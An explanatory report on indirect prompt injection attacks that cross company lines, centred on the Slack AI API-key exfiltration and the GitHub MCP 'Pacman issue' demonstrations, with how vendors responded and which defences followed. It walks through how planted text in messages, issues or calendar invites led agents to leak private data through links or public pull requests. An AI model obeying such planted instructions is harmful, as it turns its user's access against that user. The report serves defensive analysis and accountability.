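# Prompt injection incidents that cross company lines, and who took responsibility afterward

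## How one planted instruction passes through several companies' products

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model, the program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Companies now use these models to build agents, assistants that can also open a mailbox, search a firm's files, edit code or send messages. An attacker can misuse an agent without having access to it, by putting instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

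Few agents are the work of a single company. The model provider trains and supplies the model, and the agent deployer builds and operates the assistant around it. A tool vendor supplies the connector through which the assistant reads mail or changes files. The customer turns the assistant on, connects the accounts and sets the permissions. When a stranger's email causes an agent to hand over private documents, several companies' products have contributed, often without any of them malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. This is why people argue afterwards about who was responsible.

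### Why a model follows a stranger's text

The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he recalled taking it from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. The company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026).

SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous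 because language models have no such separation to enforce. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The instruction to score and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a hidden line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate can work as well as the recruiter's own instruction.

Labels in a model's input mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to rank these sources. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found that they reflect how a passage sounds much more than how it is labelled. Models therefore treat a command on a web page as a user's request if it reads like one. An earlier study, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), tested nine models and found that none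 had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor retraining the models made them separate the two reliably while staying useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the distinction into the architecture by encoding data differently from instructions when text enters the model. Its models scored better on separation but still can't guarantee it.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if it caused the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no trace in the agent's final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could read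 the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. The researchers therefore treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and say they don't estimate how common attacks are in practice.

Newer models do better on some tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, while on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks got through after 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks through the chat window and 3.77% for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These rates are low for a chatbot but more worrying for an agent that reads strangers' mail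 all day. OpenAI acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to go away completely.

### The five links of an attack

Until early 2023, most people assumed that malicious prompts came from the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious prompt is planted in content the application reads. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. The tools returned prepared content, so no real email was sent. In one test, a planted email made the application look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, as a computer worm would.

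The researchers also tested Bing Chat, a real Microsoft product running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Instructions hidden in a web page led the assistant to coax a user (one of the researchers) into giving his name, then to offer a link containing it. Bing Chat blocked certain prompts when a user typed them, but not when they came from a web page. Even here, the web page, the assistant and the model belonged to different parties.

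*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, January 2026) shows the full sequence more clearly. It describes an attack that the firm Miggo Security devised against Google's assistant, Gemini. The attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. Nothing happens until the target asks Gemini an innocent question about the week's meetings and Gemini loads the invitation along with everything else. Gemini then follows the instruction, summarises the target's private meetings, puts the summary in the description of a new calendar event, and gives the target a harmless answer. In many corporate set-ups, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. The flaw was fixed after Miggo reported it.

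The same sequence recurs in other cases of data theft, with different companies in the positions.

| Link | What happens | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An outsider's text lands where an agent can read it | The content platform: a mail service, chat app or code host |
| Retrieval | The agent fetches that text, and can reach private data too | The tool vendor, through the connector; the customer, through permissions |
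| Obedience | The model follows the planted instruction | The model provider |
| Exit | A tool call, link or image address carries the data out | The agent deployer, which decides what runs without approval and what the screen loads; sometimes the tool vendor |
| Collection | The attacker reads the data | The content platform, if the data lands there; otherwise only the attacker |

Google filled nearly every role in the calendar case, so it was fairly obvious who should fix it. The customer also played a small part, because the last step depended on the organisation's calendar visibility settings.

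The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that agents use to discover and call outside tools, which are offered by programs called tool servers. A programmer can run one company's code editor with another's model and a third's tool server. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes the usual cycle: the user sets a task, the model plans, the agent's software picks a tool and fills in the details, the tool runs, and its output goes back to the model as text. The model also reads the server's description of its tools, so a planted instruction can enter through the server itself.

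How well an agent resists prompt injection depends a good deal on the product its deployer builds around the model. Huang and colleagues compared seven such products and found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop, while Cursor, a code editor, was highly susceptible to hidden parameters and unauthorised tool calls. Results for a single model also vary with where it is used. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In the Chrome extension for Claude, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the product's improved safeguards. A customer can therefore infer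 rather little from a provider's score for its model about a product that someone else has built on it, and still less about the whole chain from outside text to final effect.

### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb, an agent can leak data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content telling the agent to read a secret and send it to them. An ordinary feature such as image loading can be enough to send it. If an assistant's window loads images from the web, the instruction can have the model write an image address that contains the secret, and the request for the image delivers the secret to the attacker's server.

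Removing any one ingredient of the trifecta stops this kind of theft. Willison, who has collected dozens of such reports, wrote that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, though the model still followed planted instructions. He also noted that a customer who connects tools from several sources can assemble the trifecta even when each tool lacks an ingredient, and then no single vendor can prevent it. A single product can also contain all three ingredients, as Willison noted of GitHub's tool server in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

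Meta's "Rule of two" turns the idea into a policy. An agent may have at most two of the properties in a session unless a human approves its actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reported that Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security told a conference in June 2026 that both ideas help limit damage but are incomplete, because researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two of the properties.

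One of OpenAI's own tests suggests that prompt injection can do harm without leaking secrets to an outsider. The company had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent, and the attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The harm came from the agent's authority to send mail in the user's name.

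The older security term for this is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He says anyone who gives a model tools should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and should put fixed limits outside the model. He also recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it reads that party's text. An agent reading a stranger's email, for example, would have only the stranger's privileges.

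Who should act depends on whether training can make a model dependable. If it can't, the responsibility falls on whoever connected the model to the mailbox and left it able to send messages. If results like those for Opus 5 hold up outside Anthropic's own tests, it becomes more reasonable to expect the model provider to deal with the problem. The evidence so far favours David C's view, because a near-zero attack success rate in known scenarios is weak protection against someone who can keep rewording the attack.

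### What "taking responsibility" can mean

A company can change its product, admit that the product had a flaw, warn its customers, or compensate whoever was harmed. Companies often do some of these without the others, though people treat them as the same thing.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT in December 2025 after the security firm Radware showed that invisible text in an email could make the assistant send out data from connected accounts. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reported Radware's statement that OpenAI had fixed the problem on 16 December without detailing how. Customers were presumably safer, but they could not tell which part of the system had changed or whether a variant of the attack would still work.

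*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examines a related attack that extracts a developer's hidden instructions from an application. The researchers notified six platforms of leaks. All six acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu rated the flaws medium severity, but the researchers concluded that the problem remained unresolved.

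OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites where they can, check confirmation requests carefully, and give the agent narrow instructions instead of telling it to do whatever their inbox requires. This advice is sensible, but it moves work onto the customer. A commentary in The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams for this reason, arguing that people can learn to recognise a scam, but only the company can repair the software.

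Demonstrations seldom cause any loss. When researchers steal their own test data, nobody needs to be compensated, so most of the public record cannot show which company would have paid for a real loss.

### How the flaws come to light

Prompt injection fits poorly into software security's routines for handling flaws. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for such reports. A CVE is a public identifier for a particular vulnerability, which lets customers track it and check whether they have the fix.

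Disclosure works best when a flaw has one owner and a definite fix. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in the prompt-leaking study, excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". All five reports behind *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) were rejected. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), however, describes a three-week public bounty by Gray Swan, sponsored by several AI developers, for indirect prompt injection against agents as companies ship them.

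Most of the known cases are demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own accounts, with no known outside victim. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams demonstrating four different attacks in ten days of July 2026. A demonstration proves that a path existed but provides little evidence about whether criminals ever used it.

Many of those demonstrating these attacks, including the security companies Miggo, Radware and Pillar, also sell defences. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* covers a report in which Rein Security set out to show that a rival type of product, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, is not enough. Rein's researchers saw no user data beyond their own test session, and they did not name the retailer, which makes the finding hard for others to check. The calendar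 and ZombieAgent reports are better supported because a repair followed each of them. A repair is decent evidence that the flaw was real, but the seller's account of how dangerous it was still warrants some scepticism, as do the reassuring figures from model providers, who are mostly testing their own products. Willison and David C are wary of the defences on sale, and Willison points out that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security.

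In one case from December 2026, the prompts came from a company rather than from researchers or, apparently, criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been using prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop sending them.

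## The view that each part behaved as designed, and the Slack AI case

A company that receives a report of prompt injection can answer that its product worked as intended. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, gave roughly this answer in August 2024, a day before it changed the product. It was responding to the attack described in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. PromptArmor, a security firm that monitors AI features in software its clients buy, had tested Slack AI, a paid feature that answers questions using a company's own messages. It found that the feature could pass a secret from one employee's private channel to a colleague who had no access to it.

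### The argument from access rules

Members of a Slack workspace, usually one company's staff, can search and read every public channel, including those they never joined. Private channels are open only to their own members. Slack AI answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation. Search software finds relevant messages, and the model receives them with the question in a single request and writes an answer. Slack explained in an April 2024 engineering post, *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*, that the search runs with the access rights of the person asking. Slack AI therefore never shows that person a message they couldn't find through ordinary search, and only they see the answer.

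Slack never set out a full defence, but a good one can be assembled from its statements. Every access rule held during PromptArmor's attack. The victim was allowed to read both the key they asked for and the attacker's message, which was in a public channel. Slack showed the attacker nothing that the rules forbade. To get the key, the attacker needed an account in the workspace and then needed the victim to click a link, and anyone with an account could already send a colleague a bad link. The rules also have an advantage over a model's judgement, because ordinary software enforces them however the model behaves. On this view, the dishonest colleague is to blame, and a messaging company can't be responsible for everything its customers' staff write to each other.

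### How the demonstration worked

PromptArmor staged the attack, which has no known victims. The user playing the victim put an API key (a code that gives software access to an online service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted a message there. Other people would see this channel only if they searched for it.

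The message named the service that the key belonged to, which made it look relevant to a question about the key. In it, the attacker instructed the model to reply with a false error and a link for logging in again. The link's address pointed to the attacker's website and contained a placeholder word for the model to replace with the real key. The attacker didn't know the key and couldn't read the channel that held it.

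When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search software retrieved the private note and the attacker's message and gave both to the model. The model followed the planted instruction. The victim saw an error and a link to log in again, and the link's address contained the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read it in the logs.

The answer cited only the victim's private channel. The attacker's message wasn't cited and didn't appear on the first page of search results, so a suspicious victim would have had little to help them trace the answer to it. This complicates the claim that every part worked as designed, because an earlier version of Slack's security page told customers that answers include citations to the source message, which they could open to verify the answer. The current page says only that answers "may include"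 citations.

PromptArmor also planted a message that made Slack AI show a phishing link when the victim asked for a summary of the day's messages from a manager. That link carried no secret. This time Slack AI's citation pointed to the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

The firm's broadest claim was that attackers could "steal anything a user puts in a private Slack channel". It had shown how to steal one API key, using a planted message written to match a question about that key. It thought other secrets were probably exposed too, because the same search had turned up other messages about API keys. That is plausible, but the planted message would still have had to turn up when the victim asked about the secret.

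### From "intended behavior" to a patch

Most of what is known about the exchange comes from PromptArmor's dated account. The last two entries also draw on Slack's statement, *Slack Security Update* (2024).

| August 2024 | Events |
|---|---|
| 14 | PromptArmor reports the flaw privately. On the same day, Slack begins including files in Slack AI's answers. |
| 15 | Slack asks for more information. PromptArmor sends more videos and screenshots and says it intends to publish. |
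| 16 | Slack asks another question, and PromptArmor answers it. |
| 19 | Slack replies that the evidence is insufficient and that the search of public channels is "intended behavior". |
| 20 | PromptArmor publishes its findings. Slack deploys a patch. |
| 21 | Slack publishes its statement. |

Slack replied on 19 August that the information requested in PromptArmor's first video had been posted to a public channel, which every member of the workspace could search. If so, the video showed no leak of private data, and Slack had some reason to find it unconvincing. But the reply addressed only whether a user may read a public message. PromptArmor had complained that a public message could control what Slack AI did with a private one.

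Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, wrote on the day of publication that Slack's reply showed it did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. PromptArmor was kinder, praising Slack's security team for responding promptly and trying to understand the report, and attributing the confusion to how new prompt injection was. It said it had published so that customers could turn off the relevant settings.

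Slack's statement begins with the blog post of 20 August and says the company launched an investigation when it "became aware of the report". It omits the private report of 14 August and the reply of the 19th, so someone who read only the statement could think Slack fixed the flaw the day it first heard of it. SC Media, a security news site, noted that Slack's advisory didn't name PromptArmor and that Slack hadn't directly confirmed that the two were describing the same issue. It's hard to doubt that they were, since the advisory referred to a researcher's post published the same day as PromptArmor's. SC Media dated the patch to 21 August, a day later than Slack did.

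Slack found something worth patching but didn't say what. It evidently kept the behaviour it had defended, because its current help pages still describe AI search as drawing on whatever the user can read. The patch may have changed how Slack AI handled links or presented retrieved messages to the model. PromptArmor reported no retest in its post, so there is no public evidence on whether a reworded instruction would have got past the patch.

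### Theft or phishing

PromptArmor described the theft of data from private channels. Slack described a scenario in which, "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data". In a longer statement in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, a spokesperson described tricking another user "into sharing sensitive data" with a phishing link.

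Neither side disputed that the attack needed an account and a click. Slack's description fits the fake link in the manager's summary well, but it leaves out the most important part of the API-key attack. Phishing victims usually hand something over, such as a password typed into a fake login page, but here the victim only had to click because Slack AI had already put the key in the link. The link also came from the company's own assistant in answer to the victim's question, which people have less reason to distrust than an unexpected message from a colleague.

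People use private channels to keep things from others in the same workspace, so an attack by a colleague is one of the main things these channels should withstand. This also weakens the excuse that an attacker needed an account. PromptArmor pointed out that insiders were already a problem for Slack's customers, citing leaks at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter.

The need for a click made the attack harder, but other products have leaked data through images that load without one. Link previews can also leak data without a click in Slack itself. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024), published a day after PromptArmor's post, explains that if a chatbot with access to private data posts a link, Slack may fetch the address to build a preview, which sends any data in the address to the server there.

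Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and it told ITPro that it would notify affected parties if it found any. No victim is known. But Slack may have been limited in how well it could search for victims, because it had said in an engineering post that search answers disappear after use and are not stored on disk. Investigators could look for planted messages in public channels, but they presumably couldn't check old answers for links with secrets in them.

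### Why permission to read each message is not enough

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) represents access rules as a set, R, of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or agent and a resource it may reach. In the same notation, call the victim V, the attacker A, the private note P and the planted message M. The rules in the Slack case were:

- (V, P) ∈ R: the victim may read the private note.
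- (V, M) ∈ R: the victim may read the planted message.
- (A, P) ∉ R: the attacker may not read the private note.

Slack's search software checked whether the victim could read both the private note and the attacker's message, and the victim could. The attack bypassed the rule that barred the attacker from reading the note, because Slack never checked that rule unless the attacker requested the note, which never happened. The model combined the two messages after the access checks, and the attacker's message determined where the note's contents would go.

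Whether the Slack case counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines it as a case where the user giving the command lacks access to a resource and reaches it through an agent that has access. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary database might ask a privileged assistant for everyone's pay. The Slack case doesn't meet this definition, because the victim was allowed to see the key. Slack's defenders can therefore reasonably argue, on technical grounds, that no user gained extra access by asking Slack AI a question.

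ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports a broader definition from the NCSC, which covers a privileged component that a less privileged attacker coerces into making a request on their behalf. The Slack case fits this definition much better, because Slack AI used the victim's access to do what the attacker wanted. The disagreement is over who gave the command. The victim typed the question, but the attacker wrote the instruction that the model obeyed, and an account of the incident has to include that instruction to explain why the key ended up in a link.

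As another possible remedy, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a model's output should contain only material that all its intended recipients may see. The proposal is meant for workplaces where several people share an interaction and checking only the requester's rights can expose restricted material to the others. Slack AI already met this standard in a narrow sense, because the victim was the answer's only intended recipient. To stop PromptArmor's attack, Slack would also have had to treat the website behind a link as a recipient.

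David C's rule of lowering a model's privileges to those of the text's author would have stopped the attack more directly. Slack AI would have had to leave out the private note once the attacker's message was in the request. But the rule would also make Slack AI much less useful, because much of its value comes from searching public and private channels together. An assistant that dropped private messages whenever a colleague's public message was relevant would answer many questions badly. Slack had good reason to keep the combined search, but it still had to deal with the danger this created.

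### Files and the administrator's setting

Slack's argument that an attacker needed an account weakened on 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, because Slack AI's answers could now also draw on uploaded files and connected drives. An outsider could hide an instruction in white text in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor thought this attack was highly likely to work but had finished testing before the change and hadn't tried it. SC Media asked Salesforce about the risk and got no answer.

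There were many possible sources. Slack's *Privacy Principles* lists uploaded PDFs, emails, Word documents and presentations as files that AI search can use, as well as linked documents from services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Box. People outside the company write many of these documents, and the employee who uploads one may not know it contains hidden text.

PromptArmor advised administrators to restrict the feature until Slack had resolved the problem. According to a Slack help page, they could include all files (the default), include only files created in or uploaded to Slack, or exclude all files. The second option removed linked documents but would not have stopped the PDF attack in PromptArmor's scenario, because the employee uploads the PDF to Slack. Excluding all files would have stopped that attack, but not the one PromptArmor had actually demonstrated, which used only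 messages. Before the patch, administrators could have prevented the message attack only by switching off AI search, and few customers would have known to do so because Slack insisted that the search behaved as intended.

AI search still reads files by default, according to a later Slack page. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* describes a finer control, since added for Enterprise customers, that lets administrators exclude channels from AI answers, but only channels they belong to. This control is poorly suited to the attack of August 2024, which used a private channel containing only the victim and a public channel containing only the attacker.

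### The unnamed model company and Slack's later defences

The attack worked only because the model followed the instructions in the planted message, but none of the main sources name the company that made the model. These include PromptArmor's report, Slack's statement, Slack's April 2024 engineering post, and the coverage in SC Media and ITPro. Rocca's announcement on Amazon's cloud-computing site, *Slack delivers native and secure generative AI powered by Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, refers only to "industry-leading third-party LLMs".

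*Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud*, a May 2026 post, names Anthropic's models among those Slack hosted in the early years, before it moved to a different Amazon service, Bedrock, around mid-2024. The post doesn't mention PromptArmor's attack or identify the model behind AI search in August 2024, so it would be wrong to blame Anthropic for the failure.

Slack had hosted the models in a sealed-off part of Amazon's cloud, where the model company couldn't see customers' data. This protected privacy, but it also kept the company from seeing messages in which it might have noticed an attack. Slack had no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it could choose another model or change the software around it but couldn't repair the model itself.

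Slack continues to present its access rules as a central protection. Slack (2025) republished the April 2024 post on its main website in July, and Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* applies the same principles to content from outside services. But the company now lists prompt injection among the risks, which its earlier security page did not. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes "context engineering" against prompt injection and URL filtering against phishing. It also says that AI systems inherit any excessive access employees already have and can process the information on a far larger scale. PromptArmor found a different problem, which did not require anyone to have excessive access.

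The URL filter could be directly relevant to the 2024 attack, since the stolen key was sent out in a web address. Slack's content filters look less relevant. According to *Securing the Agentic Enterprise*, they analyse users' queries for prompt injection and other abuse, but the victim in PromptArmor's account asked an innocent question and the malicious text came from search results. Slack's guide to these protections says administrators can turn the content filters off while the other guardrails stay on. Neither document reports how often attacks get through, so customers have no measurements to judge the guardrails by.

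In April 2024, Slack assured customers that its AI answers came from their own company's knowledge and not the public internet. The new Slackbot can also draw on outside services such as Google Drive and Box, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which reported that Slack's chief technology officer, Parker Harris, said it runs on Anthropic's Claude. Administrators can now let Slackbot search the web and draft and send emails, so a planted instruction may come from a stranger with no account in the workspace.

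## The view that the flaw lies in the agent system, and the GitHub tool server case

Slack had to defend its own product, but in the GitHub case the researchers who found the attack defended the vendor's code. GitHub hosts programmers' projects, and its official tool server lets an agent read and change them over MCP. On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security firm in Zurich, showed how a stranger could use this setup to make a user's private information public. They said the server's code was sound, the problem was "architectural", and GitHub alone couldn't solve it with a patch.

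### Harm from permitted steps

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner called the attack a "toxic agent flow", meaning a harmful series of tool calls set off by planted text. Every call in the series can be one the user wants to allow. An agent that helps maintain software has to read bug reports, open private files and propose changes, so a server that blocked any of these would be of little use. The researchers therefore wanted the controls in the "agent system" (roughly the model, the application around it and the rules on what it may do), where software can examine the calls in sequence. They concluded that any agent using the server was vulnerable, because the attack doesn't depend on a particular model or application.

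They had tested only Anthropic's Claude Desktop application running its Claude 4 Opus model, so the broader claim rests on reasoning. The reasoning is sound in that any agent with the same tools and access could make the same calls. But how often an agent would make them depends on the model, because models differ widely in how well they resist planted instructions, as Dziemian and colleagues found.

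Invariant was also inconsistent about where the flaw lay. In its post, it announced "a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub MCP server" but then said the server's code was not at fault. Placing the flaw in the agent system also suited Invariant's business, since the firm sells Guardrails and MCP-scan, which monitor traffic between agents and tools. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* noted that such tools aren't a complete fix either. These points don't refute Invariant's argument, but they are a reason to check it against what GitHub later managed to do.

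### The Pacman issue

A repository holds a project's files and their history, and its owner can make it public or private. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to the files, which the owner can accept or reject. Anyone can read the issues and pull requests on a public repository.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing invented personal details. They then filed an issue on the game, and Willison reproduced its text. In the issue, they wrote that the game's author deserved more recognition. They asked the reader to look through the README files (the introductory notes) of all the author's repositories, add a chapter about the author to the game's README, and list every other repository the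 author was working on. They added that the author didn't care about privacy.

The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude found the planted one, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the Pacman game. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. The README never changed, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out, but the data still leaked because anyone could read the pull request.

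The account and its contents were part of the demonstration, and no victim is known. The attack was nevertheless easier to carry out than the one on Slack AI, because the attacker didn't need to belong to the victim's organisation and the victim didn't have to click a link. The planted text contained a request for "all" repositories, without mentioning private ones, and the user's credential determined which repositories the agent could reach.

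The credential was an access token, which lets software act on GitHub in the user's name, and it covered both the public repository and the private ones. GitHub also offers tokens limited to chosen repositories, and a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued that the attack would fail against a token limited to the repository in use. Beurer-Kellner agreed that broad tokens were part of the problem but said people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Other commenters described giving up on GitHub's long list of permissions and creating a token with access to everything.

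### Who controlled what, and who said what

| Party | What it controlled in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| GitHub | The page where strangers file issues, the tool server, the types of token on offer, and the public page where the data ended up |
| Anthropic | The model that obeyed the issue, and the desktop application with its approval settings |
| The user | How much the token covered, whether tool calls needed approval, and the request that started the agent |

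By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user can choose "Always Allow" instead and stop checking individual actions. Invariant said many users did this, though it gave no figure.

A user who read every approval prompt would have had a fair chance of catching the attack. They had asked about issues in a public game's repository, so a request to open a private one should have looked odd. According to GitHub's June 2026 documentation, the server's file-writing tools take a file's content as an input, so a detailed prompt for the pull request's README change could also have shown the salary before it became public. But developers who use agents all day see many prompts, and DevClass described the resulting "confirmation fatigue". The MCP specification calls for human approval of tool calls, which helps only if the human checks the details of each one.

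Anthropic could point to these prompts in its defence, and GitHub could point to Invariant's own finding about its code. No statement by either company from that time has turned up, though one may exist. In its post, Invariant mentions no reply from them and doesn't say whether it contacted them before publishing. DevClass and heise online quote neither company.

DevClass wrote that everything was "working as designed". Heise online blamed careless use and also MCP itself, which it criticised for weak guidance on authentication and for putting session identifiers in web addresses. Those may be real faults, but the attacker didn't use them. The agent was already logged in as the user, so the attacker didn't have to impersonate anyone or take over a session.

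Invariant's claim that GitHub couldn't fix this alone is too strong for the attack it demonstrated. Both the private reading and the public writing went through GitHub's server, and GitHub knows which repositories are private. One Hacker News commenter suggested that the server could notify the user and ask for confirmation whenever a model tried to write to a public repository. This would have added another prompt, but it could have been done in the server. The claim is much stronger for an agent that reads private code through GitHub's server and sends it out through another company's email tool. GitHub's server would then handle only the reading, and only the agent's own software could connect the two.

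### One repository per session

Invariant's main remedy was a rule for its Guardrails product that confines an agent to one repository per session. The software compares the tool calls in a session and raises a violation if two of them name different repositories or different owners. If c₁, c₂, … are the session's calls to repository tools, and r(c) is the owner and repository named in call c, the rule is:

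r(cᵢ) = r(cⱼ) for every pair of calls i and j.

In the demonstration, the agent first read issues in the Pacman repository, so its first attempt to open a private repository would have broken the rule. The software doesn't need to recognise the planted text as an attack, which is a strength because Invariant reported that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors missed it.

The part of the rule that Invariant published compares repository names, but some of the server's search tools don't take a repository name as input. GitHub's documentation shows that the tool for finding repositories needs only a search query. A full policy would have to handle searches separately, or an agent might still find the names of private projects and make them public.

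Invariant said the rule keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", which is true, but the boundaries are narrow. A developer may need to change a private service and the public library it uses, or ask for a summary of the week's bugs across ten projects. Either job would take several sessions, with the developer carrying information between them. The rule would also stop an agent from comparing two public repositories, even though they contain no private data to steal.

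Commenters on Hacker News proposed a narrower restriction. Once an agent had read private data, its session would count as tainted and could no longer write anywhere public. An agent could work freely across several private repositories, but it couldn't read private code and then answer a public bug report, which is an ordinary thing for a maintainer to want.

Both proposals deal with leaks, but an agent can do other damage. GitHub's server has tools for deleting files and merging pull requests, so an attacker could use the agent to harm a public project even if it never accesses another one. A customer also has to know about Invariant's rule and install it. GitHub's limited tokens provide much the same separation without another product, though Invariant considered them too rigid for agents.

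### Secret scanning and hidden text

On 13 August 2025, GitHub announced that the remote server, which it runs for its users, had begun scanning the inputs to tool calls involving public repositories. If the server finds a secret such as a password or access key, it blocks the call and shows the reason. Some users can override the block. GitHub presented the feature partly as a defence against prompt injection, since planted text can trick an agent into pasting credentials somewhere public.

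This feature would help against the theft of an API key, as in the Slack demonstration. It would not have protected the user in Invariant's demonstration, whose salary and travel plans don't look like credentials. GitHub warned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". According to GitHub's guide, it is on by default for public repositories and for private ones covered by the company's Advanced Security product.

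On 10 December 2025, GitHub added two defences against harmful incoming content. One of them, content sanitisation, is on by default and removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML, and text hidden in the markings around a block of code. In GitHub's example, a code block displays a harmless line of code but hides a request for a list of the user's private repositories. The server removes the request before the model receives the block.

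Sanitisation makes attackers write their instructions where a maintainer can see them, so the instructions are more likely to be noticed. But the Pacman issue was in plain English with no hidden text, so it would have reached the model intact. Neither announcement reports a test against Invariant's attack.

### How lockdown mode works

GitHub's other December defence, lockdown mode, targets the Pacman issue much more directly. In public repositories, it filters out text by people without push access, which is the right to change a repository's files directly. Owners give this right to people they trust. If the author of an issue or pull request doesn't have push access, a request to read it returns an error. The server also leaves out comments and reviews by people without push access and passes on the rest. Private repositories are unaffected.

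By the time DevClass covered the attack, someone had proposed nearly the same filter in the server's issue tracker. DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. That objection still applies to lockdown mode, which can stop the attack but can also block the user's task. Public issues exist largely so that people outside a project can report problems, and the user in the demonstration wanted Claude to read that kind of report.

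GitHub acknowledges this in its guide for automated workflows, which lists jobs that may run with lockdown mode off, including sorting issues, planning work and detecting spam. GitHub says these jobs should have their own suitable safety controls. Whoever sets up the agent for these jobs therefore again has to decide what it can access and where it can write.

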